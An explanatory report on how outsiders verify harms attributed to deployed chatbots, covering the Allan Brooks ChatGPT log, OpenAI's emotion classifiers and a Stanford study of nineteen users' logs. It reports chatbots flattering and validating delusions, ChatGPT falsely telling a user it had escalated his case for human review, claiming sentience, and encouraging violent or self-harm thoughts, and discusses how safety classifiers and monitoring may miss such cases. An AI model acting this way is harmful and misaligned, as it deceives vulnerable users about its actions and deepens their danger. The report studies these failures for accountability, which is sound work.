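# Independent verification of reported harms from deployed AI chatbots

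## What verifying a chatbot harm involves

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that converses in ordinary language. Since 2025 a growing number of people have said that a chatbot contributed to an injury or to serious distress. Such a claim is a reported harm, whether it comes from a user, a family, a journalist, a clinician or a litigant. Independent verification means that someone outside the company that runs the chatbot checks the claim. This is difficult mostly because the company holds the evidence: its users' conversations, the hidden instructions it gives the chatbot, and the dates it changed those instructions. Outsiders usually have to start from a chat log, the saved record of a user's conversation with a chatbot, and sometimes they don't have one.

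Most reports concern delusions, suicide and self-harm, unsafe medical advice, or failed protections for minors. The delusion cases have drawn the most research. A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot reportedly validated the belief. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

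Nobody could verify these accounts, and Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning signal, without claiming to know how common such harm is or what caused it. Second-hand accounts mentioned social isolation far more often than users' own accounts did (a gap of 54 percentage points), and loss of insight more often too (38 points). People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, or families may write in only about the worst cases, and the data fit both explanations.

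Other reports arrive by other routes:

- Journalists. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, describe a trickle of press stories that became a flood in the summer of 2025. One concerned Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose chat log a former OpenAI safety researcher later examined.
- Clinicians. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, published a case of new-onset psychosis, while noting that it remains unclear how many such cases are new illness and how many are an old illness getting worse.
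- Lawsuits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

Catalogues of harm tend to mix these routes. For *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, Frances and Ramos (2025) searched news and academic databases, and they call the result "necessarily anecdotal". Their list includes both real events and stress tests, in which a tester poses as somebody in distress, so some entries involve no injured user.

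### Five questions in one report

A report of harm raises at least five separate questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Did the chatbot write it? The best evidence is a complete chat log, ideally one that somebody can compare with the company's copy.
2. Does the product still do it? Only a fresh test of the current product can answer this, since companies change their chatbots many times a year.
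3. How often does it happen? This asks for a prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs in a given period. Measuring it takes a fair sample of everybody's conversations, which in practice means the company's data. OpenAI has published estimates of its own.
4. Did it contribute to the injury? Here the evidence is the person's history, the order of events, and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot.
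5. Has the company's fix worked? Somebody has to have made the same measurement before the fix and after it.

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot in May whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets now that she feels well. The chatbot replies that she can, she stops, and in June she has a stroke. She has kept the chat log. In August the company announces a fix. In November a journalist asks the chatbot her question ten times, and each time it correctly warns the user to see a doctor first.

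An investigator can answer the first question from the log, but none of the others. The ten warnings suggest that the November product handles her wording well, but they cast no doubt on what she read in May. They are also weak evidence about frequency. Zero failures in ten tries is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The journalist would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries, yet it would still reach about 100 people in every million who ask. Her doctors would have to judge whether she would have stopped the tablets anyway or had the stroke regardless. The ten warnings also don't show that the fix worked, because nobody asked the same ten questions in July. The chatbot might have passed then too, and her reply in May might have been a rare one.

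In real cases too, the injury can be much better documented than the chatbot's part in it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man of 60 who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. For the chatbot's part, the clinicians had only his recollection. They had no chat log and inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more believable, but it can't establish what he read, and the clinicians conceded that they would never know for certain. In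 Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any condition, but this doesn't answer any of the five questions.

The difference between the first question and the second also matters in court. At least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children and dangerous advice, among other things. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), every incident in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Old chat logs could fully prove the past harm without settling that dispute.

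The companies have mostly supplied their own evidence on the fifth question. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI chose the standard and produced the figure itself.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Anyone testing a current product has to work out what exactly the product is. Its core is a language model, a large network that has learned from text to produce more text. The company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's messages that the user usually doesn't see. It also adds memory of earlier chats, filters that catch some harmful content, and often a router that decides which of several models will answer. The app is the chatbot as the public uses it, on a website or phone,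 with all of these additions. The API is the developer interface, through which programs and most researchers query a model directly, without most of the additions.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It divides the path from question to answer into nine layers and shows how much an outsider can do about each.

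| Layer | In the app | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text box, perhaps with some processing | Send identical plain text |
| Account and routing | Subscription tier, hidden trial groups, choice of model | Hold the tier fixed and rotate accounts; hidden assignment may remain |
| User context | Memory, chat history, custom instructions | Switch off the visible features and start fresh chats |
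| System prompt | Hidden company instructions | Try versions that circulate publicly, which may be incomplete or stale |
| Model settings | How much randomness and reasoning the company allows | Vary the settings that the API exposes |
| Serving computers | Queues, caches, separate clusters | Send requests at the same moment; the rest stays hidden |
| Model | The version the company has installed | Match it to the nearest API name, without confirmation |
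| Tools | Web search and similar functions | Switch them off where the app allows it |
| Output | Formatting, possible filters | Strip the formatting; earlier filtering may remain |

The model, which is what many people mean by "ChatGPT", is one of the parts an outsider cannot confirm, and there may be more than one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The company continuously retrains the router on signals such as users switching models. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing routing for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the system may move a sensitive conversation to another model, one message at a time, and then move it back. A single chat log can therefore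 contain replies from several models. Turley added that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, which helps a later investigator if the user asked during the chat.

Memory can also make a chatbot respond differently to a tester than to a user. OpenAI has described "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern. A tester with a new account has no such notes, so the same message might get a more cautious answer for a user with a history of distress than for the tester, who would have no way of knowing this.

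These layers also change over time. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt but kept the model's name. Outsiders at least know the date of that change. When a company makes a silent update, changing a model or app without a new name or an announcement, outsiders can detect it only as a drift in their own results. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot tell whether a new model, a revised prompt, some other component or a combination caused the drift.

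One workaround is to build a copy of the app through the API. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), caution that auditing a copy may mean little unless the auditors know the underlying model and the system prompt. Outsiders rarely know either for certain for the big commercial chatbots. The paper also recommends at least a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves the same way. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues more broadly that audits test either the bare model or the whole product without looking inside, and tend to overlook the components in between. Testing the whole product is usually better for checking a reported harm, because that is what the user had. However, it can show only that the product fails, and seldom which part to repair.

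### How testers stage and grade conversations

Researchers cannot ethically test a chatbot on a person in crisis, so many tests use a simulated user, which is a language model or script that plays the user. Kirgis and colleagues instructed Kimi K2, an open-weight model, to act as a seeker drawn to odd ideas. To test the ChatGPT app, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into it by hand and carried the replies back, for 20 turns per conversation. Another method, replay, gives a model the earlier messages of a real conversation and records its next reply. Replay keeps the real user's words, but the user's next message may not fit the model's new reply.

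Graders then judge the replies by applying codes, which are defined labels such as "endorses a delusion". The graders may be people or a model grader, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies. People are slow, and they disagree. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, the paired raters gave the same label for the presence of delusions 71 per cent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade the same ChatGPT replies, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant. This is somewhat reassuring about model graders, but all three may have missed the same things, and GPT-5 comes from the company whose product was being tested.

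These tests often measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it partly to training. Companies ask people to score a model's replies and then adjust the model towards replies that score well. People like to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree with them. This may be harmless in one reply, but over weeks it could harm a user who is losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues note that safety tests often use short simulated conversations, while some real conversations run for days.

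### What "independent" can mean

When researchers and companies call a study "independent", they can mean at least four things: that it took no company money, that it used no company data, that no company staff took part, or that no company could veto publication. Few studies meet all four criteria, so it helps to check which ones a study fails.

Morrin and colleagues used no OpenAI data and state that OpenAI had no role in the study, but two of them hold OpenAI funding for other mental health research. The Human Line Project, which collected the accounts, also has a stake in the subject because it exists to support people harmed by chatbots, and its chief executive is a co-author. The raters at King's College London did the coding separately, which is a reasonable safeguard. *Technological folie à deux* falls short of independence because one author works at Microsoft AI and two work at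 Google DeepMind. Neither firm makes ChatGPT, but both belong to companies that sell rival chatbots.

A veto is the hardest of the four to see from outside. A company that can block unwelcome findings can skew the published record in its favor, even if every published finding is accurate and unaltered.

Researchers without company data can get chat logs from users or buy subscriptions and test the app themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from 19 people. Neither method gives a representative sample of all conversations, so only the company can measure how often a harm occurs, and outside evaluators "must take at face value" its public reports, as Kirgis and colleagues put it. In the policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Agnew, Moore and colleagues want governments to designate trusted third-party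 evaluators and require developers to open their models to external auditors. Access to models would help auditors with testing, but to measure prevalence they would also need access to conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

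## One ChatGPT transcript examined by a former OpenAI safety researcher

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, had a complete log of the conversation that he says harmed him, so outsiders could compare his account with the messages. The New York Times published an investigation of his case in August 2025, which DT Next also ran as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In October, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, published an analysis of the same log.

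### Three weeks in May 2025

According to the technology site Futurism, Brooks at first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and getting financial advice. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, dates the change to 6 May 2025. Over 21 days, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, more than 14 hours a day on average. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. ChatGPT also encouraged him to think that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security holes he had supposedly found.

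Brooks did ask whether any of this was true. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Asking probably didn't help because he asked in the same conversation that had produced the belief.

WAER (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt ChatGPT's claims when no one responded to him, and stopped believing them after he took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. He then confronted ChatGPT, which conceded that none of it was real. Brooks described suicidal thoughts and intense shame afterwards. He is in therapy and is suing OpenAI.

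This doesn't show that Gemini was the safer product, because Gemini was given the theory without three weeks of enthusiastic conversation behind it. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, said in remarks summarised by Longreads (2025) that chatbots can struggle to recognise when a long conversation has become absurd. A fresh chat with ChatGPT might also have undermined the belief, and the log isn't enough to rule that out. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later experiment in which Gemini was one of the chatbots that encouraged a simulated user's delusions.

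### The reports that ChatGPT never made

Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler obtained the log with Brooks's permission. Adler went through all of it, more than a million words. Reading that much takes about 70 hours at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, which is one reason few cases are examined this fully. He published the results in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), a post on his newsletter.

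At the end of the log, once Brooks had realised what was happening, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks pressed it for proof, it answered that his expressions of distress had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

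None of this had a basis in fact. ChatGPT can't start a human review. It also can't access the system that flags problematic conversations, as Futurism notes, so it couldn't have known whether the conversation had been flagged automatically. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, so it can respond to a request for a report with "I have reported this" even when it has reported nothing.

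The chat log shows that ChatGPT made these statements, but checking whether they were false requires knowing how OpenAI's internal systems work. Adler knew those systems and expected the statements to be false. But ChatGPT worded them so insistently, he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user in distress would have had much less reason to doubt the chatbot and no obvious person to ask.

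OpenAI's answer is fairly credible because the company was admitting that its product had misled a distressed customer. But the answer also helps the company avoid the worse conclusion that ChatGPT sent urgent warnings and staff ignored them. It is still unclear whether an automatic filter flagged the conversation at the time, and only OpenAI's own records could show that.

Adler mentions another distressed user who, like Brooks, received such assurances. The man, who died in April 2025, had believed that he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, but it couldn't pass on his messages either.

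### How the classifiers work

Adler then tried to measure ChatGPT's behaviour across the log, using tools from OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had introduced a set of classifiers, programs that check whether a message shows a particular emotional cue. OpenAI put the code online as *emoclassifiers* in March 2025, about seven weeks before Brooks's spiral began, under a licence that lets anyone use it.

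Each classifier is a model grader with a single code to apply. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program takes a short stretch of conversation and marks the last message as the one to judge. The earlier messages are there only for context.
2. It puts one defined question to a language model. For example, does the chatbot's message use a pet name for the user?
3. The language model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". The instructions tell it to disregard any fiction that the user wants help writing, and allow it to answer "no" when a message is too short to judge.
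4. The program counts the "yes" answers.

The first set has 25 classifiers. Five detect broad themes such as loneliness or dependence, and the more specific ones run only if a related theme is found, which saves computing time. The second set has 53 classifiers and doesn't screen for broad themes first. The labels in Adler's published results don't appear in the first set, so he probably used the second.

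The classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" with him, and more than 90 per cent as affirming his uniqueness.

### What the percentages lack

These figures are consistent with what anyone can read in the log, and OpenAI would find it awkward to dismiss a measurement made with its own tools. But the figures are hard to interpret on their own.

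The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary conversations. If someone asks for a soup recipe and then for a version without onions, a helpful chatbot goes along with both requests, and a classifier might well call that unwavering agreement. The 85 per cent figure for Brooks's log would be alarming if the figure for harmless chats were 10 per cent, but hardly unusual if it were 80. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers flagged content at very different rates in everyday use, so no single rate counts as high for every classifier. Brooks's earlier chats about recipes and money would have been a natural comparison, because they would show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable with him over time.

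The study with MIT doesn't fill this gap. It ran the second set only on conversations from a trial with 981 participants, and it counted conversations where Adler counted messages. The difference matters because a single "yes" anywhere marks the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent messages, independently of each other, it will flag about 87 per cent of innocent 200-message conversations (1 − 0.99^200).

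Phang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a correction. For a conversation with N judged messages, of which m received a "yes", the corrected score is the chance that a random draw of K messages contains at least one of those m:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and K is a typical conversation length. With 200 messages, two flags and K set at 10, the score falls from 1 to about 0.10. Adler's percentages count messages, so this distortion doesn't affect them, but he couldn't have compared them with the study's conversation rates.

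The percentages also lack an error rate. OpenAI checked the classifiers against small internal sets of examples, but the paper gives no error rates for them, and it warns that accuracy depends on which language model does the grading. If a classifier catches a share s of the messages that really show the behaviour and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share it reports is

reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

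where t is the true share. Take s as 95 per cent and the reported share as 85 per cent. If f is 5 per cent, the true share is 89 per cent. If f is 50 per cent, it is still 78 per cent, but if f is 80 per cent it drops to 33 per cent. So Adler's finding would survive a rather sloppy classifier, though not one that answers "yes" to almost everything. Hand-labelling a few hundred messages, some from Brooks's log and some from ordinary chats, would show which kind it is.

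Finally, all the messages come from one user, whose case attracted attention because it went badly. More messages from the same log would add little, because a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Once ChatGPT had started praising the formula, further praise became more likely, so the log is statistically closer to one observation than to thousands. Phang and colleagues intended the classifiers to describe patterns across many users and did not expect them to be highly precise about individual interactions.

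### Could OpenAI have noticed?

Adler also argued that if anyone at OpenAI had been using the classifiers, "the concerning signs were there". The technical part of his claim is plausible, because the tools existed before May and Phang and colleagues had already made about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text.

OpenAI also had some warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The article adds that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

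It is less clear whether the classifiers would have made a useful alarm, because there is no comparison with ordinary chats. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users early in 2025. An alarm that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week would have produced 400,000 false alarms a week, far too many for people to review carefully. OpenAI might have combined several signals, such as near-constant agreement and 14 hours of use a day, or had the app automatically suggest a break. Adler similarly proposes gently nudging users to end a very long chat and start a new one. He makes a strong case that OpenAI should have tried such an alarm, but he hasn't shown that these classifiers would have singled out Brooks.

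### The support team's replies

Adler's last check was of Brooks's contact with OpenAI's support team. When Brooks realized that ChatGPT would not report its own behavior to OpenAI, he wrote to the team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described the severe psychological effect on him, the supposed threat to the world and the encouragement to build science-fiction weapons, and he offered the full transcripts.

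After exchanging messages with an automated screener, Brooks received an answer about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote again to ask whether anyone had read his message and to request escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next answer was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with a suggestion that he click "thumbs down" on bad responses.

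The replies are good evidence that the support process failed Brooks, because anyone can see, without a classifier, that they don't address his complaint. But they can't show how OpenAI usually handles such reports, or whether somebody passed this one on internally without telling him. The case also gives some reason to doubt the usual assumption that a company will learn about serious harm from the users who suffer it, since Brooks got form letters even though he was lucid by then, persistent, and had documented his case unusually well.

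### What the analysis answers

Adler is most convincing on whether the chatbot wrote the messages. He and the newspaper's reporters both worked from the log, and OpenAI has more or less conceded that the exchanges happened by describing them as "interactions" with an earlier version of ChatGPT. Nobody has published a comparison of the log with OpenAI's own copy, but there is little reason to doubt the text.

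His analysis makes it quite likely that the chatbot contributed to the injury. The log shows the order of events, including the many times Brooks looked for reassurance and got it, and Brooks says he had no earlier mental health problems. But this evidence doesn't show what would have happened to him in the same month with a more sceptical chatbot, or with none.

The log can't show how often such delusions occur. Adler told Nolan that they are "common enough" that he doesn't consider them a glitch, but this claim rests on other cases reported in the press. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported instances, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. This estimate counts only known reports and can't be converted to a rate without the number of users.

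### Testing OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that these findings concerned "an earlier version of ChatGPT". A spokesperson told Nolan that over the previous few months the company had worked with mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress. The spokesperson said ChatGPT now directed users to professional help, had stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraged breaks during long sessions.

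The statement makes a claim about whether the product still behaves this way and whether the fixes worked, neither of which Adler had tested. It doesn't dispute anything in the log, and it doesn't mention the false escalations or the support replies.

One reason to want evidence for it is that an earlier fix was not enough. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 May that OpenAI had reversed an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. Brooks's spiral began five days later, and the flattery that remained was enough to sustain it for three weeks.

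Several tests would help to settle the matter:

- Replay. A tester starts from various points in Brooks's log, early and late, and has the same classifiers grade the current model's replies and the original ones. Ordinary conversations should go through the same process, as should logs from other users. The late points matter most, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. Replay shows whether a newer model can recover from a bad conversation, but not whether it would have started one.
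- Simulated users. These can show whether the current app leads someone into a delusion from the beginning. The experiment that 404 Media describes favours OpenAI here, because a newer ChatGPT model put the brakes on the simulated user's delusions.
- Requests for a report. A tester asks the app, in many long and distressed conversations, to alert OpenAI. The right answer is that it can't, along with directions for contacting the company. This is cheap and easy to grade, provided that OpenAI first confirms that ChatGPT still lacks the ability.
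- Support records. Only OpenAI can show how many reports of psychological harm now reach a trained person, and how quickly. An outside auditor would need to draw the sample, so that the company couldn't pick its best cases.

OpenAI could also run the replay test on both the old and new versions of the app, with the hidden instructions and memory that outsiders can't reproduce. Its results would be more informative than an outsider's, but only if it committed in advance to publishing them. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler pointing out that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

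## Chat logs from nineteen users who reported harm

Adler had one log, no ordinary conversations to compare it with, and a classifier with no published error rate. A team led by Jared Moore, a computer science doctoral student at Stanford, has since studied more people and measured its grader's mistakes. In March 2026 the team published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which applies 28 codes to the logs of 19 users. In August the team replayed parts of those logs to newer models, a test close to the one that OpenAI's answer to Adler called for.

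### Who the nineteen were

The team recruited participants through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. The research project, SPIRALS, invites people on its website with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed names before sharing them and did not pass on ages or other personal details. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

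The researchers excluded non-English logs, logs they couldn't easily parse, such as image files, and logs that showed no sign of delusion. The last exclusion is reasonable in a study of what happens during delusional spirals, but because of it, the presence of delusion in all 19 logs is not a finding. People whom a chatbot talked out of a strange belief would have had little reason to volunteer, and the study can't show how common they are.

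There is decent evidence that the harm was real. One participant died by suicide, and journalists' reporting corroborated events described in some of the logs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users, who often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or expansive theories. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships. Many of the 19 also gave interviews, and their accounts matched their logs. This helps confirm the order of events, but it partly compares people's stories with their own messages, and Moore worked on both studies. The team had no medical outcomes or official diagnoses.

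The study used no company data, but OpenAI supported it with a gift and free API use, and Google with free API use.

### What the logs contain

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The smallest log has 125 messages and the largest has 121,415, which is 31 per cent of the total. If the researchers had pooled the messages, a few people would have dominated every result, so they calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the 19 rates.

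That choice can change a result substantially. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, and the average rate per participant was 9.1 per cent of chatbot messages. The pooled rate must be higher than this average, because 45,086 is 11.5 per cent of all messages in the logs, including those written by users. Heavy users evidently account for many of the romantic messages. The pooled rate describes a typical message, so the average is the better guide to a typical participant.

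Even an official ChatGPT export needs some interpretation before anyone can count messages. ChatGPT saves each conversation as a tree that branches whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message. The researchers kept the branch marked as current, or the deepest one if none was marked. They also dropped hidden messages, which typically carry system instructions, tool results or other context. The analysis may therefore omit harmful replies that users saw and then regenerated, as well as hidden text that influenced the remaining replies.

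### From messages to codes

Five of the researchers read samples of all the logs and three logs in full. With guidance from a psychiatrist, the team drew up 53 candidate codes and reduced them to 28 over several rounds. It picked codes for behavior that looked potentially harmful and was fairly common in these logs, so some high rates were to be expected. The written definitions are quite strict. For example, "Endorses a delusion" excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions.

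Nobody could label 391,562 messages by hand for 28 codes, so the team used a model grader:

1. A program gives Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, one message to judge, the three messages before it, and the definition of one code with examples.
2. The model writes a short reason, copies out the words that support it, and gives a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable).
3. The program turns the score into a yes or a no. For most codes a score of 7 or more counts as yes. For the codes about self-harm and violence, and for a few others, the cut-off is 9.

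A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. For the most serious codes, the team preferred missing real cases to raising false alarms, because a false alarm would amount to an accusation.

To check the grader, the researchers took 560 messages, 20 for each code. Ten of each 20 were messages the grader had marked yes, and ten were chosen at random. Three of the researchers labelled each message without seeing the grader's answer, and they used the majority answer. They knew the codes well but weren't independent of the study.

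| | Humans: yes | Humans: no |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: yes | 183 | 116 |
| Grader: no | 8 | 253 |

### Cohen's kappa

The grader agreed with the humans on 183 + 253 = 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9 per cent. This sounds good, but two graders who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

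Chance agreement depends on how often each side labels a message yes. The grader labelled 299 messages yes (53.4 per cent) and the humans labelled 191 yes (34.1 per cent). If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be yes 0.534 × 0.341 = 18.2 per cent of the time and both would be no 0.466 × 0.659 = 30.7 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is about 49 per cent. Kappa is then (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or 0.566 when calculated from unrounded figures. Agreement was therefore a little over half of the way from chance to perfect.

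The humans also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.613, so the grader's performance is respectable for this task.

However, the grader produced 116 false positives and only 8 false negatives. Half of the sample was messages it had already marked yes, which left more room for false positives, but it also flagged too many of the 280 random messages, 49 compared with the humans' 25. Its accuracy on those messages was 87.1 per cent, lower than the 91.1 per cent it would have scored by marking them all no. The study's rates are therefore probably too high overall, and some codes are much worse than others.

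| Code | Average rate | Flags in the check that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
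| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.1% of chatbot messages | 3 of 10 |

### How far to trust the main rates

The finding that chatbots claimed to be sentient is the best supported. Humans confirmed nearly all the flags, and chatbots made such claims to 18 of the 19 participants. The code is broad enough to include "I love you", but a user who already suspects that the chatbot is alive may well take those words literally.

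The figure for users' delusional thinking is less reliable. A third of the flags checked were wrong, though the grader also missed two messages that the humans counted. The code for misrepresented abilities, which would cover the false promises of escalation that Brooks received, is even less reliable. Every participant's log has at least five such flags, but the humans rejected most of the ones they checked and often disagreed with one another.

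The most quoted result is that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 80 per cent of their messages, although the study's summary chart gives the figure as more than 70. A message counts as sycophantic if it matches any of several codes. Most of the total comes from the code for affirmation, which includes ordinary encouragement and reassurance. In the later replay study, for example, a model congratulates a user on 30 days of sobriety, and the grader gives this appropriate reply 10 out of 10 for positive affirmation. Agreement regardless of the facts must therefore be rarer than 80 per cent, but these codes don't show by how much. The study also doesn't compare these logs with those of users who came to no harm. Adler's percentages were hard to interpret for the same reason.

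The researchers were more careful with messages in which users spoke of suicide or violence. Two of them read every such message the grader had flagged and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal or self-harm thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. This review removes false alarms, but it can't recover messages the grader missed, such as those that use euphemisms.

After a user voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts within the next three messages in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent. (One passage of the study gives 17 per cent for encouragement, probably by confusion with the figure for discouragement.) In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company for destroying his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

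The one-third figure is alarming but less certain than it looks. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the grader to classify the chatbots' replies. When humans checked ten of its flags for facilitating violence, they confirmed only three, which is compatible with a true share of correct flags anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. They agreed with one another on 19 of the 20 messages for this code, so vagueness in the definition doesn't explain the errors. However, the check drew its flags from all kinds of conversation, and a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just threatened somebody. Only two participants wrote five or more of the violent messages, so the figure mostly describes how chatbots treated a few people. Two readers could check the replies to all 82 messages in perhaps a day, which would be well worth doing.

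When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The same doubts apply to these figures, since humans again confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitation.

A grader like this can support broad statements, such as that chatbots often claimed feelings in these logs. It is also a good first filter. In the check, it caught 183 of the 191 messages that humans counted, though only 19 of 25 among the randomly selected messages. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular reply was harmful, and the researchers recommend it only for broad statistics or for choosing what people should read.

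### Romance and long conversations

The study also reports that messages with romantic interest come before much longer continuations. For each code, the researchers fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (fraction of the conversation already over)

If b were 0.7, there would be about twice as many remaining messages, because e^0.7 is about 2. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the estimated number of remaining messages was more than double.

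The result means that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations about twice as long. The number of messages remaining equals the total length times the fraction still to come, and because the equation holds that fraction fixed, only the total length can vary. The result doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking, because the same pattern would appear if long conversations gave romance more time to develop.

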